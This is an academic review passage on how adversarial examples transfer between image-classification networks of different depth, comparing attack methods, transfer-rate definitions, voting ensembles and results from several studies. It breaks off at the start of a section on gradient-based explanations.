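# Transfer of adversarial examples between convolutional networks of different depth, and how voting ensembles respond

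## Adversarial examples, transfer and voting ensembles

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture whose pixels someone has changed, within a small set limit, so that a classifier that got the original right gets the altered version wrong. The change is usually too faint for a person to notice. An attacker normally computes it for one neural network, but the altered picture often fools other networks too, including those with many more or fewer layers. Researchers call this transfer. It lets an attacker fool a classifier without access to its inner workings. How much a defender gains from letting several networks vote also depends on transfer, because the vote goes wrong only when the altered picture fools enough of the networks.

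### Convolutional networks and their depth

A neural network is a chain of functions. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, write it as

f(x) = f⁽ᵏ⁾( … f⁽²⁾( f⁽¹⁾(x) ) )

where each f⁽ⁱ⁾ is one layer. A layer takes the numbers from the layer before it, forms weighted sums of them and applies a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights so as to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the output lies from the correct label. In a convolutional network, most layers slide small filters across the image, so the same few weights serve at every position and respond to local patterns such as edges. The last layer gives one score per class, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

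Most experiments use one of three collections of labelled pictures: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes).

Depth is the number of layers with learned weights. It is easiest to study within a family of networks that share one design and differ in depth. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced the VGG family, which uses 3 by 3 pixel filters, and reported that accuracy improved as depth increased to 16–19 layers. The versions used in transfer studies are VGG-16 and VGG-19.

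Simply adding layers stops working at some point. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained two plain networks on ImageNet. The one with 18 layers had an error rate of 27.94%, and the one with 34 layers did worse, at 28.54%. The deeper network also made more errors on its own training images, which rules out overfitting as the cause. Their remedy was the skip connection. A small block of two or three layers computes some function F, and the block then adds its own input back in:

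y = F(x) + x

If a block has nothing useful to add, training can push its residual function F towards zero, so that the block passes its input through unchanged. With skip connections, the 18-layer network's error barely changed (27.88%), while the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%. The ResNet family has versions with 18, 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers.

Comparing ResNets by the layer counts in their names does not always isolate the effect of depth. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 use blocks of two 3×3 layers, while the three deeper versions use blocks of three layers, with filters of 1×1, 3×3 and 1×1. Going from 34 to 50 layers therefore changes the type of block as well as the depth, whereas ResNet-101 differs from ResNet-50 only in one stage, which has 23 blocks instead of 6. A deeper network also does not always need more computation, since ResNet-152 needs 11.3 billion multiply-add operations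 per image and VGG-19 needs 19.6 billion.

### Computing an adversarial example

Training holds the pictures fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss. An attack holds the weights fixed and changes the picture to raise it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the attacker's problem as a constrained maximisation:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

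Here L is the loss, θ the weights, x the original image, y its correct label and δ the perturbation. ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the perturbation budget. The budget has to be given with its scale, because 8 on the scale from 0 to 255 is about 0.031 on the scale from 0 to 1. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example more loosely, by the designer's intent and by its resemblance, to a human, to a valid input. The budget replaces that resemblance with a numerical limit that a program can check.

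An attack is untargeted if any wrong label counts as success, and targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label. It is white-box if the attacker knows the weights of the network under attack, and black-box if not.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the cheapest attack in common use, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

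x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y) )

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. FGSM uses only the sign of each rate and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss.

One step of the attack can be worked out by hand for a classifier with four input pixels and no hidden layers. Its weights are w = (2, −3, 1, −2), and it answers "class A" when the score w·x is positive and "class B" otherwise. The image x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2), with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, belongs to class A. Its score is 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.4, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 0.60 for class A. The loss rises as the score falls, so the gradient of the loss has the signs (−, +, −, +). Moving each pixel by ε = 0.1 in the direction of its sign gives x′ = (0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3), whose score is 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.4 − 0.6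 = −0.4. The probability of class A drops to 0.40, so the classifier now answers "class B".

The score fell by 0.8, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of pixels, so a real image with many thousands of pixel values can change class under a far smaller ε. Goodfellow and colleagues tried FGSM on a classifier of this type, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. At ε = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

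For a classifier without hidden layers FGSM finds the worst perturbation within the budget. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, and it pays to take several small steps and look again after each. That is projected gradient descent (PGD):

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign( ∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y) ) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the projection Π moves any pixel value that is more than ε from the original back to the limit. In the four-pixel example, three steps of 0.04 would change each value by 0.12, Π would reduce this to 0.1, and PGD would give the same result as FGSM. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and found that the final losses for each image were close together. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

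Some attacks search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, rather than working within a fixed budget. They stop just past the network's decision boundary, which matters a lot when the same image is tested on a different network.

### Transfer between networks

The source network, often called the "surrogate" in papers, is the one the attacker uses to compute the adversarial example, and the target network is the one the attacker then tries it on. In the four-pixel example, a second classifier with weights (3, −2, −1, −3) scores the original image at 0.1 and x′ at −0.6, so the attack transfers. A third, with weights (1, 1, −1, 2), scores them at 0.8 and 1.1, so it becomes more confident in the right answer.

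Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered both adversarial examples and their transfer. They reported that networks with different numbers of layers, different starting weights or even separate training images often misclassified the same altered images. They measured this on MNIST, using networks without convolutions. Images altered to fool a network with two hidden layers produced an error rate of 28.9% on a linear classifier, while images altered to fool that linear classifier produced only 2% on the deeper network. This was an early sign that transfer between a deep and a shallow network can be stronger in one direction than the other. The numbers are rough evidence, because the average size of the perturbation differed between source networks and the error rates included images that a classifier would get wrong even unaltered. One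 of the other linear classifiers misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images.

### Which images count

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples from a source that the target misclassifies. Everything depends on what goes into the denominator. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 images. Before the attack, the target has 800 of them right, and source and target both have 700 right. After it, the target errs on 514, of which 190 come from the 200 it already had wrong. One experiment then yields four different rates:

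| Images counted | Number | Target's errors | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 1,000 | 514 | 51.4% |
| Images the target had right | 800 | 324 | 40.5% |
| Images both networks had right | 700 | 294 | 42.0% |
| Images both had right and that then fooled the source | 560 | 280 | 50.0% |

Counting all images is hard to defend, since an attack that altered nothing would score 20% in this example. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts only images that the target first classified correctly, to separate failures caused by the attack from existing errors. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) used a stricter filter, choosing 100 ImageNet images that all five of its networks classified correctly. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018)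 applies the same filter to 5,000 images.

Other work, such as *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020), counts only pictures that fooled the source. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting measure the fooling rate and defines it as Q/P, where P is the number of examples that fool the source and Q is the number of those that also fool the target. The survey's glossary defines "fooling rate" without that condition, so readers can't tell from the name alone what was counted. The condition can also make a weak attack look strong. If only 10 pictures in 1,000 fool the source and 9 of those fool the target, the rate is 90%.

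Requiring every network in a study to be right also has the drawback that the set of pictures depends on which networks the researchers included. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, used seven networks, including the old and fairly inaccurate AlexNet, and only 19,025 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images passed the filter. Half of these changed class in at least one network under ordinary noise or a change of contrast, without any attack (the limit was 38 on the 0-to-255 scale). They then drew 1,000 of the remaining pictures at random, 10,000 times over. Across these draws, the transfer rate for a single pair of networks varied by up to 12.5 percentage points. Small differences between two networks in a study with few pictures therefore deserve little trust. With 100 pictures, a rate of 80% has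 a standard error of 4 points from sampling alone.

Counting transfer the same way does not make two studies' rates comparable. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2016) used images that all eight of its networks classified correctly, and counted only the altered images that fooled the source network. Liu and colleagues' count is equivalent, because every altered image in their main experiment fooled its source. Both studies tested examples made on ResNet-101 against ResNet-50. Rozsa and colleagues found that 12.13% of their FGSM examples transferred, while Liu and colleagues, using an optimisation attack, found that 79% did (they report the target's remaining accuracy, 21%). The most likely reason for the difference is the size of the perturbation. Rozsa and colleagues sought the smallest change that would fool the source, while Liu and colleagues allowed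 a root-mean-square change of about 24 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale and noted that their own examples with small perturbations transferred poorly.

### Three ways to combine networks

An ensemble combines several networks, its members, into one prediction. The usual purpose is accuracy on ordinary pictures: He and colleagues won the 2015 ImageNet classification contest with an ensemble of ResNets. Write pₘ(c) for the probability that member m gives to class c, and ŷₘ for the class it names, which is the one with the highest probability. The ensemble picks the class c with the largest total, and the total can take three forms:

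- Majority vote: Σₘ 1[ŷₘ = c]
- Accuracy-weighted vote: Σₘ wₘ · 1[ŷₘ = c]
- Probability averaging: (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(c)

The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside holds and 0 if not, and M is the number of members. In a majority vote, the class with the most votes wins, even if it gets half the votes or fewer. The weight wₘ rises with the member's accuracy aₘ on ordinary data. A common choice is the log-odds, ln(aₘ / (1 − aₘ)), and a simpler one is aₘ itself.

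Here are four members looking at one picture:

| Member | Accuracy | Log-odds weight | Cat | Dog | Fox | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | cat |
| 2 | 60% | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | cat |
| 3 | 90% | 2.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | dog |
| 4 | 80% | 1.39 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 | fox |

Majority voting gives cat, with two votes to one each for dog and fox. Log-odds weighting gives dog, with 2.20 against 1.39 for fox and 0.81 for cat. Averaging gives fox, with 0.54 against 0.26 and 0.21 for the other two classes. Weighting votes by plain accuracy would give cat again, with 1.2 against 0.9 for dog and 0.8 for fox, so "accuracy-weighted" can refer to rules that give different answers.

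Suppose the picture shows a cat, member 3 has made an ordinary mistake and an attacker has fooled member 4. Averaging lets member 4 decide the outcome because it is very confident, while the majority vote counts it only once and gives the right answer. If the picture shows a fox and there has been no attack, averaging is the only one of the three rules that gives the right answer.

Attackers also use ensembles. Liu and colleagues computed adversarial examples on several source networks at once, reasoning that a perturbation that fools all of them will probably fool an unseen target too. The defender's ensemble classifies images, while the attacker's supplies gradients for altering them. The two ensembles may have no network in common, in which case the attacker depends wholly on transfer. They may also consist of the same networks, if the attacker has obtained the defender's weights. Even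 then, the attacker cannot run FGSM directly on the vote, because a tiny change to a pixel almost never changes any member's vote, so the gradient of the vote count is zero nearly everywhere. The attacker uses the members' probabilities or losses instead.

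## Experiments that measure transfer between networks of different depth

The results of a transfer experiment with several networks form a table with one row for each source and one column for each target. Each column shows which sources work best against one target, and each row shows which targets are easiest to fool from one source. A network's depth can matter in either role. Comparing how often A's adversarial examples fool B with how often B's fool A changes both the source and the target, so that comparison alone can't show whether A is a good source or B is an easy target.

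### Depth on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Wu, Zhu, Tai and E tested depth most directly, in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They began on MNIST with fully connected networks, where every unit in a layer takes input from every unit in the layer before. The networks had 0, 2, 4 or 8 hidden layers of 500 units each. FGSM with ε = 40 on the 0-to-255 scale, about 0.16 on the 0-to-1 scale, produced these transfer rates in per cent:

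| Source | Target: 0 hidden layers | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hidden layers | – | 62.9 | 62.9 | 64.4 |
| 2 | 52.9 | – | 48.3 | 49.4 |
| 4 | 47.3 | 43.1 | – | 44.8 |
| 8 | 31.2 | 29.2 | 29.0 | – |

In this experiment, the rate depended much more on the depth of the source than on the depth of the target. For every target, the rate fell as the source got deeper, from about 63% for the network without hidden layers to about 30% for the one with eight. No source's rate varied by more than 4.6 points across its three targets.

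The top row needs some caution because Wu and colleagues report test accuracies above 98% for all their MNIST networks, including the one without hidden layers. That network is a linear classifier, and linear classifiers usually score several points lower on MNIST. The other three rows show the same decline, from about 50% to 45% to 30%.

The result also conflicts with Szegedy and colleagues' early measurements on these digits, in which adversarial examples made on the deeper network transferred better. Their attack looked for minimal changes, whereas Wu and colleagues allowed the same 40 levels per pixel for every source network. Studies of convolutional networks also differ in whether they minimize the change or fix a limit for it, and this affects which source network's examples transfer best.

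For CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues used three small ResNets, with 20, 44 and 56 layers, and a DenseNet, a design in which each layer also receives the outputs of the earlier layers in its block. FGSM with ε = 10 gave these rates:

| Source | Target: ResNet-20 | ResNet-44 | ResNet-56 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | – | 70.4 | 64.0 | 71.6 |
| ResNet-44 | 65.4 | – | 57.1 | 65.8 |
| ResNet-56 | 66.2 | 62.9 | – | 40.3 |

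The shallower source does better against ResNet-44, ResNet-56 and the DenseNet but, as the authors note, not against ResNet-20. The one large gap is in the last column, where the rate drops from 65.8% for ResNet-44 to 40.3% for ResNet-56. That drop is hard to attribute to depth, because the same ResNet-56 did slightly better than ResNet-44 against ResNet-20. Excluding the 40.3% result, the shallower source never leads by more than 7.5 points. Target depth has an effect of similar size, since for any given source, the deeper of two ResNet targets was 3 to 8 points harder to fool.

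### Depth on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Wu and colleagues compared two networks from each of three families. The attack started from the original image and took five steps of size 5, with a total perturbation limit of ε = 15 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

| Source | Target: ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | VGG-13 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | – | 43.4 | 58.0 | 51.7 | 49.2 | 35.8 |
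| ResNet-101 | 57.2 | – | 41.6 | 40.0 | 46.9 | 43.2 |
| VGG-13 | 26.8 | 10.8 | – | 90.7 | 15.9 | 11.7 |
| VGG-16 | 26.1 | 11.1 | 91.1 | – | 16.8 | 13.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 63.8 | 50.7 | 58.7 | 57.8 | – | 73.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 56.3 | 54.6 | 56.0 | 55.9 | 78.5 | – |

Adversarial examples made on ResNet-18 fool ResNet-101 43.4% of the time, and those made on ResNet-101 fool ResNet-18 57.2% of the time. This difference doesn't establish that the deeper network is the better source, because ResNet-18 is also the easier target of the two for every other network in the table. For instance, examples made on VGG-13 fool ResNet-18 26.8% of the time and ResNet-101 only 10.8%.

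A fairer comparison uses both ResNets to attack the same third network, and the better source then depends on the target. Against VGG-16, the shallow ResNet has a clearly higher success rate than the deep one (51.7% to 40.0%). Its rate is only slightly higher against DenseNet-121 (49.2% to 46.9%), and it is lower against DenseNet-161 (35.8% to 43.2%).

The same method works for the whole table. Each family has a shallower and a deeper member, and four networks outside the family can serve as a common target or a common source. That gives 12 comparisons for each role, or 24 for each with the accompanying FGSM results. The deeper member was the harder target to fool in all 24 comparisons, but the shallower member was the better source in only 14 of 24. The comparisons overlap, so these counts don't amount to a statistical test.

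Wu and colleagues advise attackers not to use deep networks as sources, though they admit that they do not fully understand the effect of depth. They base this advice partly on a separate experiment that tested adversarial examples from many source networks on VGG-19. The most effective sources had both a low error rate and few weights. However, the number of weights is a poor measure of depth. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) lists 138 million weights for VGG-16 and only 8.2 million for the much deeper DenseNet-121. DenseNet-121 was also a better source than ResNet-18 against ResNet-101, VGG-13 and VGG-16, despite having more than six times as many layers.

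A longer, 100-step attack on other members of the families also gave mixed results. As a source, ResNet-34 was about 6 points better than ResNet-152 against VGG-13 and VGG-19, but 1 point worse against DenseNet-121. VGG-19 was 2 to 3 points better than VGG-13 against all three networks outside its family.

The advice to use a shallow source holds in fairly few cases. A shallow ResNet is a better source than a deep one against VGG targets, by 6 to 16 points. Against DenseNets the advantage shrinks or reverses, and in the VGG family the deeper networks are mostly the better sources. Wu and colleagues also show that noise in the source's gradient lowers transfer, which may partly explain the advantage of shallow sources where it exists.

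Other evidence supports the finding about targets. In white-box attacks, Su and colleagues needed slightly larger changes to fool the deeper members of the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families. Mądry and colleagues found that networks with more capacity resisted attacks better, although they added capacity by widening layers rather than increasing depth. Accuracy may also explain some of this, since it usually rises with depth within a family. Su and colleagues list an accuracy of 75.6% for the 50-layer ResNet and 77.8% for the 152-layer one.

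### Transfer within a family

In the ImageNet table, adversarial examples transfer between VGG-13 and VGG-16 about 91% of the time, but from VGG-13 to ResNet-101 only 10.8% of the time. Here family matters far more than depth. Transfer between the two DenseNets is also high, at 74% and 79%. However, examples made on ResNet-18 fool VGG-13 (58.0%) more often than they fool ResNet-101 (43.4%). This may be partly because the two ResNets are 83 layers apart and use different blocks, while the two VGGs are only three layers apart.

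Rozsa and colleagues found the same ordering at much lower rates. With FGSM, 29.0% of the examples made on VGG-16 fooled VGG-19, and 27.6% of those made on VGG-19 fooled VGG-16. Between two versions of GoogLeNet (an early Inception network) trained by separate groups, the rates were 14.2% and 12.9%. Only 8.0% of the examples made on ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-101, against 12.1% in the other direction. Su and colleagues, by contrast, report rates close to 100% between networks of different depth within the VGG, ResNet or DenseNet family, and often much lower rates to other families. They suggest that an attacker could use this difference to identify a hidden target's design.

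The size of the changes explains most of this spread from 8% to nearly 100%. Rozsa and colleagues made minimal changes, and Wu and colleagues limited theirs to 15 levels. Su and colleagues allowed changes of 0.3, apparently on a 0-to-1 scale, where 0.3 equals about 77 levels.

Stopping at the smallest change that fools the source network also affects which source looks best. In Rozsa and colleagues' experiment, the ResNets, which were the deepest and most accurate networks tested, were generally the best sources, and examples made on the eight-layer AlexNet almost never transferred. The ResNets were also the hardest networks to fool, so their examples carried larger changes. For one photograph of a tiger shark, the largest change to any pixel was 1 level when the source was VGG-16 and 9 levels when it was ResNet-152. Rozsa and colleagues assume that these stronger perturbations made the ResNets'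 examples transfer better. Their ranking is useful for comparing how well minimal examples transfer, but it isn't a reason for an attacker with a fixed limit on perturbation size to ignore the advice against deep sources.

### The disagreement over VGG

Su and colleagues tested transfer from each of 18 ImageNet networks to the other 17, for a total of 306 pairs. Examples made on VGG-16 and VGG-19 transferred significantly better than those made on the other networks under every attack they used. Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, reached a similar conclusion on CIFAR-10, where examples made on VGGs fooled ResNets more often than examples made on ResNets fooled VGGs. They averaged over five training runs of each design and recommend VGGs to attackers. In Wu and colleagues' ImageNet table, however, the two VGGs are by far the worst sources against networks outside their own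 family. Examples made on VGG-13 fool ResNet-101 10.8% of the time, while those made on ResNet-101 fool VGG-13 41.6% of the time.

Su and colleagues' larger perturbation budget can't fully explain their result. When they repeated the test with a budget of 0.1, about 26 levels, adversarial examples made on the VGGs still transferred very well. That budget is not far above the 15 levels that Wu and colleagues allowed.

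The VGGs also differed. Wu and colleagues used versions with batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of each layer and wasn't part of the original design. Ravikumar and colleagues tested VGGs with and without it. Between their separately trained copies of VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, PGD examples transferred 58.6% of the time without batch normalisation and 83.0% with it. These figures cover only transfer from one VGG to another, so they don't show whether batch normalisation weakens a VGG's attacks on ResNets.

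The datasets may also matter. Ravikumar and colleagues write that their CIFAR-10 pattern holds on ImageNet only to a certain extent, and that rates there were much lower throughout. Another possible cause is how Su and colleagues handled networks with different input sizes. They cropped the altered picture when the target's input was smaller than the source's, and added a white border when it was larger. Both operations change the picture as well as the perturbation, and may produce errors unrelated to transfer.

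None of these studies varied one of these conditions while holding the others fixed, so the disagreement remains unresolved. VGGs look like good sources on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet when the budget is large. On ImageNet with a budget of 15 levels, an attacker would do better with a DenseNet.

### How the attack changes the answer

Ravikumar and colleagues also measured transfer between networks of the same depth and design. They trained ten copies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights, attacked each one, and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the other nine. They counted only images that both the source and target networks classified correctly and whose adversarial versions fooled the source.

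The experiments used three attacks. PGD limited the perturbation to 8 levels. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the source network's prediction. The Carlini–Wagner attack also keeps the change small, but its setting κ (kappa) controls how far the wrong class's score must exceed the scores of the other classes. With κ = 0 the attack stops at the decision boundary, and with κ = 30 it goes well past it.

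| Attack | Transfer rate | Average largest change to a pixel (levels out of 255) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 89.9% | 8 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 30 | 82.9% | 22 |
| DeepFool | 5.5% | 2 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 0 | 3.9% | 5 |

Between networks of the same depth and design, the transfer rate ranged from about 4% to 90%, depending on the attack. This is a much wider range than the 34-point gap between the shallowest and deepest sources on MNIST. An example that only just crosses one network's decision boundary will often still be classified correctly by another network. For PGD, the rates had a standard deviation of only 1.1 points, so random differences in starting weights probably don't explain gaps of several points between depths.

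The choice of attack can also reverse the ranking of source networks. Under PGD, adversarial examples from ResNet-18 transfer to its own copies far better than those from VGG-11 do to theirs (89.9% against 58.6%). Under DeepFool, VGG-11 has the higher rate (15.8% against 5.5%). In the ImageNet experiment of Wu and colleagues, the ranking of a shallower and a deeper source also reversed. Against DenseNet-161, ResNet-18 was a slightly better source than ResNet-101 with one-step FGSM (30.0% against 28.7%), but with five steps ResNet-101 was better by more than 7 percentage points.

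Studies disagree on whether extra attack steps improve transfer. Su and colleagues found that fewer steps usually gave better transfer. Wu and colleagues found that five steps gave better transfer than one in most pairs of networks, except when a VGG attacked a network from another family, where one step was better in all eight cases. Claims that adversarial examples from deep networks transfer badly should therefore be reported with the attack, the number of steps and the perturbation budget.

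### Accuracy and training

A shallow network can also be a bad source. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues found that FGSM examples from LeNet, a small early convolutional network with an accuracy of 76.9%, fooled ResNet-20 only 29.0% of the time. Examples from the much deeper DenseNet, which had an accuracy of 94.2%, fooled it 72.0% of the time. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to accuracy, because a network that has learned the task poorly has its decision boundaries in different places from networks that have learned it well. AlexNet, the worst source in Rozsa and colleagues' study, was also the least accurate network there, with an error rate of 43%. Because LeNet and AlexNet are both shallow and inaccurate, these results can't show which property made them poor sources, but they do show that advice to use shallow sources needs a condition about accuracy.

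LeNet misclassified 25.4% of the adversarial examples from ResNet-20 and 23.1% of ordinary test pictures. If the first figure counts all test pictures, the attack added only about 2 points to LeNet's error rate.

It is less clear whether more accurate networks are harder to fool. Rozsa and colleagues concluded that better networks need larger changes before they fail. Su and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite. They fitted a line through the networks with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness. Along that line, halving the error rate lowers the change needed to fool a network by about 0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale, or 5 levels. Rozsa and colleagues moved each picture along a single direction until the label changed, while Su and colleagues recomputed the direction at every step and aimed for a particular wrong class. Moving along a single direction may be a poor way to attack a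 ResNet, in which case Rozsa and colleagues overestimated how robust the accurate networks were.

Training affects transfer even between networks with the same design and nearly the same accuracy. Ravikumar and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with two common optimisers (rules for adjusting the weights), SGD and Adam, and reached about 93% accuracy with both. With the Carlini–Wagner attack at κ = 30, examples from SGD networks fooled Adam networks 88.3% of the time, while the rate in the other direction was 14.9%. Asymmetric transfer between two networks therefore does not by itself indicate that depth is responsible.

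Most of that gap probably comes from the size of the changes. Those in the examples from SGD networks were nearly four times as large in L2 norm, although κ was 30 in both cases. The sizes probably differ because networks vary in the range of their raw scores, which makes a fixed margin easy to reach on some and hard on others, as Su and colleagues remark about their own tests. Under PGD, which fixes the size of the change directly, the rates were 91.6% from SGD to Adam and 95.3% from Adam to SGD.

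### Adversarially trained sources

Adversarial training, a larger intervention, computes adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested how it affects a network's usefulness as a source of transferable adversarial examples. They applied it with a small budget of 2 levels to 36 designs, including vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and relate every patch to every other instead of sliding filters across the image.

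The transfer test used four small sources (DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and the transformer ViT-Tiny) and eight larger targets, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels. It followed gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the picture, with momentum carried from one step to the next. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet pictures, so a lower number means more successful transfer. The first row averages the accuracies the paper lists for unaltered pictures.

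| | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Standard sources | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained sources | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarial examples made on adversarially trained networks lowered accuracy by 51 to 52 points on both standard and adversarially trained targets. Examples made on standard networks lowered it by 45 points on standard targets but only 16 on adversarially trained ones. Awad and colleagues think that adversarial training makes networks rely on whole objects and their parts more than on fine texture. Different networks share those features, so a change that disturbs them can fool many networks.

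In their results for individual pairs, examples from the standard DenseNet-121 transferred better to a deeper convolutional network than to a transformer. They left DenseNet-201 with 8.5% accuracy, but lowered ViT-Base only from 83.8% to 53.1%. Examples from the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 were much more effective against ViT-Base, lowering its accuracy to 34.6%. Between networks of the same family, standard sources transferred better than adversarially trained ones when the target was also standard. The adversarially trained DenseNet-121 left DenseNet-201 with 12.0%, compared with 8.5% for the standard source, and the pairs from EfficientNet-B0 to B7 and from ViT-Tiny to ViT-Base show the same pattern.

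This experiment shows that adversarial examples transfer from shallow to deep networks, but not whether a deeper source would have done better, because every source was a small network and every target a large one. Awad and colleagues also attacked their adversarially trained networks directly, and depth made very little difference there. ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers kept 13.2%, 13.4% and 14.1% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 4 levels.

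Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran a broader comparison with nine attacks and 181 networks. The defended networks came from RobustBench, a public collection of networks with published defences. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 levels, adversarial examples from undefended sources raised the error rate of defended targets by 2.5 points on average, while those from defended sources raised it by 7 to 9 points.

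Fenaux and colleagues then tested whether adversarial examples transfer better from more robust sources. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by how well each resisted a strong white-box attack, then randomly drew one source from each tenth of the ranking. For all nine attacks, the correlation between robustness and transfer lay between −0.5 and 0.5, and they concluded that the source's robustness is not a significant factor. But with only ten sources, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relation.

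This is compatible with the findings of Awad and colleagues, and the two studies agree on defended targets. Awad and colleagues compared networks with and without adversarial training, whereas the correlation is across networks that all have some defence. Having a defence may make a source more effective against defended targets, while further robustness may add little.

The two studies conflict on undefended targets. Awad and colleagues found that adversarial examples from adversarially trained sources transferred to these targets somewhat better than examples from undefended sources, while Fenaux and colleagues found that they transferred far worse. In the latter study, examples from adversarially trained sources raised the targets' error rate on CIFAR-10 by 15 to 22 points, compared with 71 points for examples from undefended sources. On ImageNet, the increases were 5 to 8 points and 33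 points, respectively.

The most likely reason is the size of the attack's budget relative to the source's robustness. Awad and colleagues trained with 2 levels and attacked with 16, so the attack could change images far more than the source was trained to resist. Fenaux and colleagues attacked with 4 levels on ImageNet and 8 on CIFAR-10, the budgets RobustBench uses to evaluate its defended networks. If a source resists most changes of the permitted size, an attack on it may find few adversarial examples to transfer.

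One of the nine attacks fits this explanation. It first trains the source further in the ordinary way at a high learning rate, which Fenaux and colleagues suspect removes much of the source's robustness. On CIFAR-10, the attack raised the error rate of undefended targets by 89.5 points even when it started from the most robust source they used.

### Large budgets and ordinary errors

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, warn that common tests overstate transfer because they use untargeted attacks with large budgets, often 16 levels. A change of that size can degrade a picture enough to lower any network's accuracy, even if source and target share no weakness. Their main remedy is to use a budget of 4 levels and test only on pictures that every network in the comparison classified correctly before the attack. They also use targeted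 attacks at 16 levels, since general damage to a picture is unlikely to produce one particular wrong label. They do not object to testing with a single source, which their own protocol requires.

They also argue that similar architecture alone does not explain transfer. In their tests, adversarial examples could transfer poorly between two networks with the same architecture if only one had been made robust.

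The first warning applies to several of the results on depth. Wu and colleagues used 15 levels, Awad and colleagues 16, and Su and colleagues up to about 77. Su and colleagues' counts have a further problem, because they left out pictures that the source network misclassified but apparently kept those that the target misclassified. All 18 networks classified only 327 of the 1,000 pictures correctly. The least accurate network gets only 41.5% of ImageNet right, so many of its errors under attack may not be caused by the attack.

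Wu and colleagues used ImageNet pictures that every network classified correctly. Adversarial examples made on ResNet-18 fooled ResNet-101 43.4% of the time, while those made on VGG-13 with the same perturbation budget fooled it only 10.8% of the time. General damage from a change of this size therefore probably accounts for no more than about 11 of the 43.4 points, and the rest depends on the pattern of the change.

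The same check is less reassuring for ResNet-18 as a target, because even the least effective adversarial examples, those from VGG-16, fooled it 26.1% of the time. Some of the advantage of deeper targets may therefore come from greater robustness to any perturbation of this size, whichever network produced it.

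## Why adversarial examples transfer, and what depth has to do with it

Most explanations of transfer start from gradients. An attack raises the target network's loss more when the source network's gradient is closely aligned with the target's, and when the target's loss rises steeply.

### A first-order estimate

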